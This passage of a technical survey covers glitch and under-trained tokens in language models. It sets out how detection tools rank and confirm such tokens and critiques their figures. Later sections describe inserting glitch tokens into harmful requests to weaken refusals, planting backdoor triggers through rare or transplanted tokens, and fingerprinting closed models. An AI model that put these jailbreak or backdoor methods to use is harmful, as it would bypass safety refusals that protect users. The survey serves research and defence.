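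All this favours text continuation, rather than an under-trained token, as the explanation. It isn't conclusive, because Austin's Nerdy Things could test the model only from outside, without access to its embeddings or training counts. Nicholls (2026), in *What Claude Saw Below*, reached a similar conclusion after generating several hundred replies, many of which drew on details in his account's saved memory. He noted that Anthropic had made no public comment. After 2 August he could no longer trigger the effect reliably in Opus 5, which may mean Anthropic had fixed it.

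Unicode has no seahorse emoji, but duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 and Claude have treated it as real. An explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?* is that the model forms a hidden state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no output embedding matches it, and the model then writes something else. An under-trained output embedding could produce a similar mismatch when a model tries to write a real token, but the seahorse emoji has no correct token to train.

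Repetition loops are equally ambiguous evidence of glitch tokens. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reports that Claude Opus 4.6 filled about 1,000 tokens of its reasoning with the word "are", one of the most common words in English. A reply to the post describes this as a known problem that also affects other models. Tang and colleagues' example for GPT-6 is a bug report about an endless repetition loop. Without evidence that a particular token in the input triggers the loop, the report doesn't show that GPT-6 has glitch tokens.

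## How under-trained tokens are detected

Re-splitting a token's text can show whether that token causes a failure, but someone must first suspect the token. Modern vocabularies have 100,000 entries or more, and prompting a model with each one can take more than a day. Most detection methods therefore rank the tokens using the model's vectors or internal values, then prompt the model with only the most suspicious ones. The methods differ in how they rank tokens and, more importantly, in which replies they count as failures.

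### Scoring the vocabulary

Later work uses a method by Land and Bartolo as a baseline. The method, which won them an Outstanding Paper Award at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2024, starts by sorting the vocabulary. Some tokens hold only part of a character, so they can't appear in a prompt as text. Others are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them. Land and Bartolo therefore report both groups separately and exclude them from the later steps.

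They then give each remaining token a score. For models with untied embeddings, the score is the length of the token's input embedding, since weight decay or a small starting value usually leaves unread vectors short. For tied models they use direction instead, because the output vectors of unseen tokens all move the same way. They take a set $R$ of tokens known to be unused, such as numbered placeholders, and average their output embeddings:

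$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i$$

Each token's score is its cosine distance from this average:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Suppose two placeholders have the output embeddings (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), so that $u_{\text{ref}}$ is (−3, 0). Three other tokens then score as follows:

| Output embedding | Cosine similarity to $u_{\text{ref}}$ | Cosine distance |
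|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| (−0.5, 2) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| (1, 2) | −0.45 | 1.45 |

The token at (−2, 0.5) is the most suspicious. Doubling the length of its vector would not change its score. This property is useful in tied models, where rare tokens can have short or long vectors.

A shift shared by all the vectors in a matrix makes them look alike, which might hide this signal. Land and Bartolo noticed very similar vectors in the Gemma models and tried correcting for this by either subtracting the centroid or removing the direction along which the vectors vary most. In Gemma 2B, the uncorrected score led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, subtracting the centroid led to 3,310, and removing the direction led to 2,889. In Gemma 7B, all three gave between 797 and 802. The corrections probably matter so little because the method uses only the order of the scores, which a shift can leave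 mostly intact even when it squeezes all the distances into a narrow range.

### Confirming the candidates

Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts, because a model may still handle a token correctly even if its vector looks suspicious. One prompt shows a device that copies its input, with 19 identical examples of the token going in and coming out. Another shows an assistant that explains what strings mean and begins each answer by quoting the string. The third repeats the token many times. A model that has learned to read and write the token should easily predict it in all three.

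Land and Bartolo use three prompts to test each token, and the model generates three tokens for each prompt. They record the tested token's probability at each of the nine steps and confirm it as under-trained if the highest value is below 1%. A token that has a 2% probability at a single step is therefore not confirmed, even if the model never repeats it.

In most models, Land and Bartolo confirmed between 5% and 50% of the tokens they tested as under-trained, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In Qwen1.5 32B, however, they confirmed 2,450 of 2,966, or 83%. With a share this high, there are probably more under-trained tokens just beyond the 2% cut-off, so the count for that model is likely too low.

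The test can also wrongly confirm a well-trained token as under-trained. Jamba's start-of-text marker shows clear signs of training, but the highest probability the model gave it was about $10^{-8}$, because the model receives the marker as input at the start of documents and never has to output it. Models with a strong preference for English can also fail the test on well-trained tokens, by translating a foreign word instead of copying it.

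### The check against OLMo's training data

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, but those of OLMo v1.7 did. Land and Bartolo used that model to compare the scores, the token counts from the first pass through the training data, and the model's behaviour.

The scores rose with the training counts, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the three prompts on every testable token in the vocabulary to see how many tokens the 2% cut-off misses.

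| Tokens tested | Number tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All testable tokens | 49,575 | 191 |
| The 2% with the shortest input embeddings | 993 | 175 |

Testing only the 2% of tokens selected by the cut-off found 92% of the confirmed under-trained tokens. About one in six of these candidates were confirmed, compared with about one in 3,000 of the other tokens. The number confirmed ranged from 175 to 179 across five versions of the score, which probably explains why Land and Bartolo's main results give 178 for this model.

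This is strong evidence that short input vectors identify tokens that were rare in OLMo's training data and that it can't produce. But it comes from a single model whose developers applied weight decay to all the input embeddings, which is the ideal case for the method. Length also doesn't track frequency closely in every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the most frequent tokens have shorter vectors than moderately rare ones. A low score in that model can still identify tokens that never appeared in training, but the scores of other tokens are a poor measure of how often they appeared.

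### What different models need

The right score depends on the model's architecture and training. For a model with untied embeddings, the length of a token's input embedding is the most convenient score because it needs no list of known unused tokens. It works only if the embeddings of tokens unseen in training end up shorter than trained ones, which was not true of OLMo v1. It also misses tokens that often appear in the model's input but never in its output, such as Jamba's marker.

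For a tied model, someone has to choose the reference tokens by hand. Reserved placeholders, padding rows and the bytes F5 to FF are good choices, since none of them should occur in ordinary text. Checking the placeholders' vectors first helps, because some special tokens have had some training.

The cosine score also relies on the output layer having no separate bias for each token. GPT-J and Phi-2 have such biases, but their input and output embeddings are untied, so Land and Bartolo used the input embeddings instead.

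The tests did not include models whose tokenizers use Unigram, the main alternative to BPE. A Unigram tokenizer is built by removing entries from a large initial vocabulary, so it leaves no fragments from earlier merges. Developers can also let it randomly vary how it splits the same text during training, which gives rarely used tokens more exposure. The scores should still apply because they depend on embeddings, not merges. The check for unreachable tokens would need more care, because a token that is never the tokenizer's first choice may still have appeared in some of the random splits.

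All these scores require the model's weights. For closed models, researchers have to rely on prompts and on what they know of the tokenizer.

### Clusters in the embeddings

Li and colleagues plotted Llama 2 7B's tokens in two dimensions and saw that most glitch tokens lay close together. Their tool, GlitchHunter, uses this to avoid testing the whole vocabulary:

1. It builds a graph that links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding matrix, with stronger links between closer tokens.
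2. It divides the graph into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.
3. It tests a random 5% of each cluster with prompts and discards clusters in which no sampled token fails.
4. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until it discards nothing more. The tokens left at the end are its result.

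On eight models, GlitchHunter took 41 to 124 minutes, while testing every token took 237 to 644 minutes. Li and colleagues report that 99.4% of the tokens GlitchHunter returned were glitch tokens (its precision) and that it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (its recall).

There are reasons to doubt these figures. The procedure returns whole clusters after testing only a twentieth of each, so near-perfect precision is surprising. One comparison method picked half of the vocabulary at random, which should find about half of the glitch tokens. Li and colleagues report that it found an average of 39% over 100 runs, which is too far from 50% to be chance. When the developers of a rival tool ran GlitchHunter on five models, its recall was only 26.5%.

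A method based on clusters will also miss glitch tokens that lie among ordinary ones. Hubs may also cause problems, because the graph would link each one to thousands of unrelated tokens. Li and colleagues did not examine this.

### A classifier on internal values

GlitchProber, the rival tool, detects glitch tokens using the differences Zhang and colleagues found between normal and glitch tokens in attention weights and MLP values. It first asks the model to repeat a random 10% of the vocabulary and labels each token as normal or glitchy. It records the attention weights and MLP values for each prompt in a chosen range of layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2 7B) and compresses them to 75 numbers. It then uses these numbers and the labels to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two groups.

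The classifier then labels the other 90% of the vocabulary. For each token, the model processes the prompt once but doesn't have to write an answer. If the classifier predicts that a token is a glitch token, GlitchProber prompts the model to repeat it and keeps the token only if the model fails.

This last step guarantees a precision of 100%, because the tool never returns a token that passes the test. Recall is therefore the only informative measure. Zhang and colleagues report an average recall of 64.5% over five models. Their abstract gives an average F1 score of 0.86, which combines precision and recall. With perfect precision, that score would require an average recall of at least 75%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. GlitchProber took an average of 89 minutes per model, compared with 473 for GlitchHunter and 1,610 for testing every token.

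The classifier learns to predict whether the model will fail to repeat a token when given one particular prompt. If the wording of that prompt causes the model to fail on a well-trained token, the classifier learns to flag that token too. The classifier also needs new labels for every model.

### A search for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and supplies the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should be the one in the question. They measure the model's uncertainty about it as entropy,

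$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\,\log p(v \mid t)$$

where $p(v \mid t)$ is the probability that the model writes token $v$ when asked to repeat $t$. If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it divides the probability equally among 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6.

Computing the entropy of every token would mean running the model on the whole vocabulary. GlitchMiner saves most of this work by estimating the entropy of nearby tokens from one it has already measured. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $c$ is the current token, the estimate is

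$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

The gradient $\nabla H(c)$ shows how the entropy would change if the current token's embedding moved slightly. If the current token has an entropy of 3 and the gradient is (2, −1), a neighbour whose embedding differs by (0.2, −0.1) has an estimated entropy of 3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 3.5, and one that differs by (−0.2, 0.1) has an estimated entropy of 2.5.

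At each step, GlitchMiner makes this estimate for the 32 untested tokens nearest to the current one and tests the eight with the highest estimates. Of those eight, the token with the highest measured entropy becomes the next current token. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, and Wu and colleagues found far fewer glitch tokens when the search could select from the whole vocabulary. The starting point made little difference.

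In this comparison, a token counts as a glitch token only if none of three repetition prompts makes it the model's top prediction. The table shows how many glitch tokens each of three methods found when it could test 2,000 tokens.

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's method | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
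| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo's method on average, but almost four fifths of the difference came from the two Llama models and Mistral 7B. With only 1,000 tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Land and Bartolo's method found more, 664 to GlitchMiner's 568. In Qwen2.5 7B, nearly every token that either method tested was a glitch token, so the results for that model can't show which method is better.

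The comparison also favours GlitchMiner somewhat, because one of the three test prompts is its own search prompt. Wu and colleagues describe Land and Bartolo's method as a search for short vectors, but it uses cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma. The table measures success at finding tokens that models fail to repeat, which is a different aim from finding under-trained tokens.

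A model can misread a glitch token and still produce low-entropy output, as ChatGPT seemed to do when it consistently returned "182" for " TheNitromeFan". A search for high entropy is likely to find such tokens late or not at all.

### Testing every token

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the USENIX Security conference, describes GlitchQuiz, a method that relies entirely on the model's answers. It uses the three tasks from Li's catalogue: repeating a token, spelling it and counting its characters. Tang, Qi and colleagues report that it finds more glitch tokens than earlier methods.

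For their later work on repair, Tang and colleagues ran these tasks on every entry in ten models' vocabularies. They scored repetition by an exact match, spelling by the order of the characters and counting by the number in the reply. They classified a token as a glitch token if it failed any task. Testing the full vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B this way takes almost 385,000 prompts.

An exhaustive test checks every token, so it doesn't miss tokens whose vectors are in unexpected places. But it also applies its definition to entries that Land and Bartolo exclude, such as tokens that contain only part of a character. For these, the correct answer in the counting task is the number of bytes, which a model can easily get wrong even if the token is well trained.

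### Why the counts disagree

Five works give counts for Llama 2 7B, for Llama 3 or 3.1 8B, or for both. Land and Bartolo used the base models, and the others used chat versions. The last column combines Llama 3 with Llama 3.1.

| What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% at all nine steps (Land and Bartolo) | Most suspicious 2% | 20 | 556 |
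| Not the top prediction under any of three prompts (GlitchMiner) | 2,000 | 532 | 1,164 |
| Wrong reply to a request to repeat the token (GlitchProber for Llama 2, GlitchQuiz for Llama 3.1) | All | 6,425 | 11,733 |
| Wrong reply to any of three tasks (Li and colleagues for Llama 2, GlitchQuiz for Llama 3.1) | All | About 2,300 | 22,026 |

The figure of 2,300 is not in Li's work directly, but follows from the number of glitch tokens GlitchHunter found and its recall.

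For Llama 3, the broadest count is 17% of the vocabulary, about 40 times the strictest count of 0.4%. The 2% limit probably explains little of this gap, since testing OLMo's whole vocabulary raised its count only from 175 to 191. Most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

The tests differ in their thresholds and in the wording of their prompts. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 5% and a wrong one 90%, the token passes Land and Bartolo's test but fails GlitchMiner's. GlitchProber used a single task, repeating a token, and flagged 6,425 tokens in Llama 2, almost three times as many as Li's three tasks combined. Li's prompts began the answer for the model ("Of course! Here is the repeated string:"), whereas GlitchProber's only asked the question. The chat model probably failed on many of the 6,425 tokens because of how it phrased or corrected its replies.

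The tests also require different abilities, so a well-trained token can fail each of them for a different reason.

| Test | What the model must do | How a well-trained token can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | Read it and write it as a single token | It occurs in training only as input |
| Top prediction | Read it and prefer it to all other tokens | The model writes the same text with smaller tokens |
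| Repetition, scored on the text | Read it and write the same characters | The model completes a fragment, such as "ysics" to "physics" |
| Spelling | Know its letters and their order | Training text rarely spells the word out |
| Counting characters | Know its letters and count them | The model counts badly |

The broad count ranks Mistral 7B differently from the strict count, which suggests that the broad count doesn't mainly measure under-training. In the strict count, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 53 tokens in version 0.3, or 0.17% of its vocabulary, well below Llama 3 8B's 0.4%. In the broad count, based on three tasks, version 0.2 has the highest rate of Tang's ten models, at 19.5%.

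### Is a counting failure a sign of under-training?

Tang and colleagues argue that counting failures are specific to particular tokens, and they find that the repair methods they compared rank in the same order when the counting task is left out. Neither point shows that those tokens were rare in training.

Comparing failure counts across model sizes is a better test of whether ability or exposure matters more. If models of different sizes share a vocabulary and were trained on similar text, each token appeared about equally often in their training. A type of failure that is much less common in the larger model therefore probably depends more on ability than on exposure. The table groups the tokens by the tasks they fail.

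| Tokens that fail | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Change | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% | 23,464 | 21,740 | −7% |
| Spelling, but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% | 11,688 | 7,820 | −33% |
| Only counting | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% | 13,135 | 6,485 | −51% |

In both families, the larger model has slightly fewer repetition failures than the smaller one, but about half as many or fewer tokens that fail only counting. Land and Bartolo's strict count also falls only modestly, by 17%, from 556 in Llama 3 8B to 462 in Llama 3 70B. So if a model can repeat and spell a token but can't count its characters, that is poor evidence that the token is under-trained.

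Exposure could still matter, because a larger model may also learn more from the few times it sees a rare token, and the two Gemma models may have had different training data. This also doesn't mean that most repetition failures come from under-training, since 11,733 is still 21 times Land and Bartolo's count. Running the three tasks on OLMo v1.7 would give a more direct answer, because its training counts would show whether the tokens that fail each task are rarer than similar tokens that pass.

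## Attacks that use rare tokens, and what such tokens reveal

Detection methods produce lists of tokens that a model handles badly. Anyone can put one of these tokens in a prompt, which can weaken the model's refusals. People can also use rare tokens to plant hidden behaviour in a model, to prove who made it, or to learn about its vocabulary and training data.

### Unsafe outputs

In August 2026, Tang and colleagues reported in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* that models exposed to glitch tokens gave unsafe outputs at an average rate of 96.36%. The rate fell to 2.87% after they edited the tokens' embeddings, a repair they call GlitchEdit. They disclosed the problem to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

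*GlitchPatch*, a later study by many of the same people, found a much lower rate. Tang and colleagues prepared 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. GPT-5.6-Terra, acting as judge, rated 23.4% of the replies unsafe overall. The rate was 30.9% for Mistral 7B, 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

*GlitchPatch* reports following the earlier study's procedure and reproducing its result, but 23% is too far below 96% to count as a reproduction. Differences in the models, requests, tokens or judge could each explain part of the gap. Neither figure is a general rate for glitch tokens. The earlier study's abstract mentions "straightforward exploitation methods", so the 96% may describe what a deliberate attacker can achieve, while the 23% describes the effect of simply inserting an arbitrary glitch token.

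Both figures also need a baseline, because models sometimes answer harmful requests that contain no glitch token. *GlitchPatch* does not test requests without glitch tokens, and the earlier study's abstract does not report how often models answer them. The closest substitute is how repairing glitch tokens changes the results on the same requests. The second column below gives the average share of all glitch tokens that each method repaired in the three models.

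| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber (corrects internal values) | 26% | 21.2% |
| GlitchCleaner (adds a small trained module) | 73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchEdit (edits embeddings) | 60% | 8.8% |
| GlitchPatch (re-splits the text) | 87% | 6.1% |

The last row is the most informative because re-splitting changes neither the model nor the wording. About 17 of the 23 percentage points therefore seem to come from how the tokenizer divided the text. The remaining 6 points include requests with a glitch token that GlitchPatch couldn't repair, and possibly some errors by the judge, which agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 outputs.

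GlitchCleaner repairs more tokens than GlitchEdit but leaves almost twice as many unsafe outputs. So a model that can again repeat, spell and count a token may still respond abnormally to a harmful request containing it. *GlitchPatch* describes GlitchEdit as targeting unsafe behaviour directly, which may explain the difference. That targeting also means the 2.87% from the earlier study can't serve as the missing baseline, since GlitchEdit may suppress unsafe outputs unrelated to glitch tokens.

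These results are weak evidence about under-training in particular, because Tang and colleagues took the tokens from the broad set they counted using three tasks, which probably includes many well-trained ones. Separate tests of tokens that fail only the counting task and tokens that never occurred in training would show which group weakens refusals.

The earlier study also found that the effect carries over to models with other tokenizers, to commercial models and to moderation systems, which screen text for harmful content. This transfer is surprising if the cause is a badly trained vector, because another tokenizer may split the same string into ordinary tokens. Overlapping vocabularies could explain some of it, since those of Llama 3 and Qwen both extend OpenAI's cl100k. Where vocabularies don't overlap, the transfer suggests that odd strings can disturb a model's refusals however the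 tokenizer splits them. Comparing these strings with equally odd ones made of well-trained tokens would separate the two explanations.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that someone builds into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that backdoors in pretrained language models can survive fine-tuning by another developer. Their triggers included rare strings such as "cf".

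A rare token suits a backdoor because ordinary training data barely changes its input vector. In an untied model, only weight decay affects the input vector of an absent token. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.1, the vector keeps its direction and $e^{-0.02}$, or about 98%, of its length. The protection is weaker in a tied model, where the push on absent tokens' output vectors also moves their input vectors. In both kinds of model, fine-tuning changes the layers that process the vector, so a backdoor may still disappear.

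Ordinary data also rarely sets off the trigger. Users don't type the token by accident, and standard benchmarks don't contain it, so the model behaves normally in tests.

Developers sometimes transfer tokens from one model (the donor) to another (the recipient) by rebuilding each missing vector from tokens that both models share. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* shows that a donor can contain an extra token that is inert there but disrupts the recipient, which then produces the token at a high rate. Checking the donor's behaviour would therefore not reveal the problem. Outlier detection also missed the token, and it persisted through fine-tuning and through merging the model's weights with another's.

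### Ownership fingerprints

Developers can use the same mechanism to prove that someone has copied their model. *REEF* (2024) describes watermarking methods that inject a backdoor trigger, so that a model derived from the original produces specific content when given the trigger. To check a suspect model, the owner only needs to send it a prompt containing the trigger and read the reply.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *UTF*, made such fingerprints from under-trained tokens. They selected candidates by the direction of their output embeddings, then fine-tuned each of four models to answer one sequence of 11 to 15 of these tokens with another of five. This took 6 to 26 minutes and hardly affected accuracy on two standard benchmarks. All four models learned the fingerprint. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it survived later fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples.

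Cai and colleagues also tested whether the tokens needed to be rare, using fingerprints made of either random tokens or Chinese and Japanese characters mixed with arbitrary tokens. The table shows how many of 500 random inputs triggered each fingerprint by mistake.

| Model | Under-trained tokens | Random tokens | Characters and arbitrary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
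| Vicuna 7B | 2.8% | Not learned | 0% |
| AmberChat | 0% | 40.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 0% | Not learned | 100% |

Installing a trigger evidently does not require rare tokens, since all four models learned the mixed fingerprint. Rarity seems to help more with keeping the trigger specific. But the test favours under-trained tokens, because its inputs were random sequences from the whole vocabulary, which resemble a random-token fingerprint much more than a sequence of under-trained tokens. Each model also learned only one fingerprint of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

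Cai and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the method makes a fingerprint easier to search for. The most suspicious 2% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 640 tokens, which can form about $7 \times 10^{30}$ sequences of 11 tokens, far too many to try. Yet a thief might not need the right sequence, because one random input in 18 produced the secret reply in Llama 2. A thief who finds the reply can train the model to stop giving it. These accidental triggers don't weaken the proof of ownership, because a model without the fingerprint would be very unlikely to reply with the same five rare tokens.

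### What gpt-oss revealed about GPT-5

OpenAI has not released GPT-5's weights, but it has released those of gpt-oss, which uses the same o200k vocabulary. In September 2025, a researcher sorted gpt-oss's tokens by the length of their embeddings and tried the unusual ones on GPT-5. This search found the Abkhaz word that GPT-5 repeated in Malayalam.

The shortest vectors, about 2 long, belong mainly to reserved tokens. The longest English ones, up to 247 long, belong to common words and words typical of code and reasoning, such as " accordingly" and " code". But Abkhaz words and Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites also have vectors longer than 200. If the model had never been trained on these phrases, weight decay should have left their vectors as short as those of the reserved tokens.

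The researcher took about 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and asked GPT-5 four times to translate each one. Of the 49 tokens with published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and failed on 19 every time. Claude 4, included as a control, translated all of them correctly throughout, so the tokens can be translated.

Correct translations are good evidence that GPT-5's training text contained the phrase, because a vector that training never changed holds no information about its token's meaning. Copying a token would be weaker evidence, since a model might do that without knowing what the token means.

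A model's failure to translate a phrase is poor evidence that the phrase was absent from the training data. GPT-5, its two smaller versions and both gpt-oss models failed every time to translate "彩娱乐彩票", a lottery phrase. But the phrase's vector in gpt-oss has a length of 208, about 100 times that of the reserved tokens' vectors. Training must have changed that vector without teaching the model to translate the phrase.

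The output embeddings add a puzzle. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* factors gpt-oss-120B's output matrix as $W = USV^\top$, using singular value decomposition, and gives each token $v$ the score

$$\mathrm{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k\,|U_{vk}|$$

where $S_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. The work presents the score as a measure of how strongly a token takes part in the matrix's dominant directions. But $US = WV$, and multiplying by $V$ only rotates the vectors, so the score is the sum of the absolute coordinates of a token's output vector in rotated axes. It therefore mostly reflects the vector's length.

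The average score is 9.95, but the reserved tokens score about 0.63 and a group of Chinese lottery phrases scores about 0.87. So phrases of the same kind seem to have some of the longest input vectors and some of the shortest output vectors. This is hard to explain, because in ordinary pretraining a model is trained to predict nearly every token in its input. One possible exception is fine-tuning that trains the model to predict only its replies, not users' prompts, but there is no evidence that the phrases came from such training.

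GPT-5 may have seen some of the phrases on the code-sharing site GitHub, since the ones it recognised tended to have more search results there. Across the five models, the rank correlation between search results and correct answers was 0.448. Some of the GitHub pages are spam and others are blocklists for content filters, so a model could have learned a pornographic phrase from a blocklist. The correlation doesn't establish GitHub as the source, since phrases that are common there are probably common elsewhere too.

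In their study of Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues make a comparison that helps distinguish the effects of the phrases themselves from the effects of encoding them as single tokens. GPT-4 Turbo's older vocabulary contains none of the phrases as single tokens, so the model processes each one as several smaller tokens.

| Model | Explained, normal tokens | Explained, spam tokens | Repeated, normal tokens | Repeated, spam tokens |
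|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.1% | 72.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 54.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo repeated all the spam phrases, so they aren't inherently hard to copy. They are somewhat harder to explain than normal phrases, but this difficulty accounts for only about 14 points of GPT-4o's 44-percentage-point gap.

### Identifying closed models

Customers of an online model service can't see which model answers them. *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?* (Świstak, 2026) mentions reports from September 2026 that some Chinese providers had secretly redirected their users to Anthropic's models. Asking a model for its name is unreliable. In Świstak's tests, Meituan's LongCat 2.0 called itself Gemini, and Qwen2.5 72B called itself Claude. One line in the system prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 call itself "Super-LLM".

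Glitch tokens can also hint at which tokenizer a model uses, because a model is unlikely to fail to repeat a particular odd string unless its tokenizer makes that string a single token. In 2024, researchers asked Mistral's closed models to repeat strings that were under-trained tokens in various open models. The "medium" model failed on strings typical of Llama 2, which was consistent with a leaked early version that had suggested Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B. The "large" model failed on strings typical of Mistral's own smaller models. It also sometimes replied with special control markers that later turned out to be in the tokenizer of Mistral's open 8x22B model.

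Similar tests distinguished generations of Claude. The researchers took long fragments from the published Claude 2 tokenizer, such as "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of the longer token "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of these fragments caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none seemed to in the Claude 3 models. This is consistent with signs in Anthropic's software that the tokenizer had changed.

When two models fail on the same rare tokens, that is better evidence of a shared vocabulary than of shared weights. For example, GPT-2 and GPT-J both fail on " TheNitrome", although different organisations trained them. The leak makes the case for Mistral's "medium" model stronger than the repetition failures alone would.

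Other methods can identify a model without glitch tokens. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asked models trivial questions in four languages, each with a one-word answer, such as a random number between 1 and 100. The distribution of answers differs between models. By this test, one service sold as a company's own flagship model was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that models favour at several layers, and even excludes tokens with unusually long or short output embeddings. Świstak advises treating every such test as a clue and combining several.

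### What a vocabulary entry proves

A vocabulary is direct evidence about the data used to train the tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used the order of BPE merges to estimate that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code.

Rare tokens can reveal something more specific, namely whether the developers used a particular dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, model this as a threshold. A string $t$ enters the vocabulary if

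$$\mathrm{freq}_{\text{other}}(t) + \mathrm{freq}_D(t) \ge \theta$$

where $D$ is the dataset in question, $\mathrm{freq}_{\text{other}}$ is the string's count in the rest of the data and $\theta$ is the count needed for a place. If the developers left $D$ out, the second term is zero.

Suppose a string becomes a token if it occurs at least 10,000 times in the tokenizer's training data, and a username occurs 7,000 times in one forum's archive and 6,000 times elsewhere in the collected text. The username becomes a token only if the developers included the archive. A word that occurs two million times elsewhere becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary doesn't show whether they did. This threshold rule simplifies BPE, whose merges depend on one another, but it explains why usernames and product codes reveal so much about the training data.

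Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, tested the idea by training tokenizers with and without given datasets. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, their best method reached an AUC of 0.771. The AUC is the probability that the method ranks a dataset the developers used above one they didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Datasets were easier to detect when they were larger or the vocabulary was larger. Jain and colleagues improved on this by measuring how much of a dataset's text is made up of rare tokens. They also found that removing rare tokens from the vocabulary doesn't fully hide a dataset, because the way its text then breaks into fragments can still reveal that it was used.

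Tokens are weaker evidence about the model's training data than about the tokenizer's. Tong and colleagues assume that the tokenizer and the model learned from much the same data, but this assumption often fails for glitch tokens. They give " davidjl" as an example of how a token can expose the use of a Reddit user's data. The token shows that text with this username was in the tokenizer's training data, but GPT-4 could not repeat " davidjl", which suggests that little of that text was in the model's training data.

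The same limit applies to an estimate by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted the relation between a token's number and its frequency in public datasets, then applied it to the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, which is token 185,946 in o200k. They estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of the Chinese training data, and that her name occurred about 2.6 times as often as "您好", a polite "hello". When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and trained a new tokenizer, the name became token 181,497, close to its number in o200k.

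That agreement supports the estimate for the tokenizer's data, although the method is only moderately precise. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on mC4, where they could check the answer, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while the true figure was 2.14%. They present the result as an estimate for GPT-4o's own training data, but they can't verify this. If OpenAI kept filtering that data after building the tokenizer, the model saw less of this material than one would infer from the token numbers.

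## How rare tokens mislead interpretability research

Interpretability researchers often try to work out what a vector inside a model represents by listing the tokens that match it best. Rare tokens can reach the top of this list because their own vectors are long or share a direction with those of other rare tokens, even when the tokens are unrelated to what the vector being interpreted represents.

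### Naming a vector by its tokens

One method lists the tokens whose embeddings lie closest to the vector, by cosine similarity or Euclidean distance. Another is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes a hidden state $h$ from an intermediate layer and decodes it as if it came from the last one:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h)$$

Here $u_i$ is the output embedding of token $i$ and Norm is the model's final normalization.

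Researchers use the same method to name features, the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few directions chosen from a large set. *SCOPE* (2025) describes how the website Neuronpedia multiplies a feature by the output matrix and shows the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) treats a feature's top 20 tokens as "a faithful explanation of the feature's role".

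These lists can be ambiguous even when every token is well trained. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-2B a sentence about a programmer who has reproduced a crash, ending in "and filed a". The logit lens scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect", but "bug" has one output vector for all its senses, so the score alone doesn't show which sense produced it. With a rare token, the score may not reflect any sense of the word.

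### Length and shared directions

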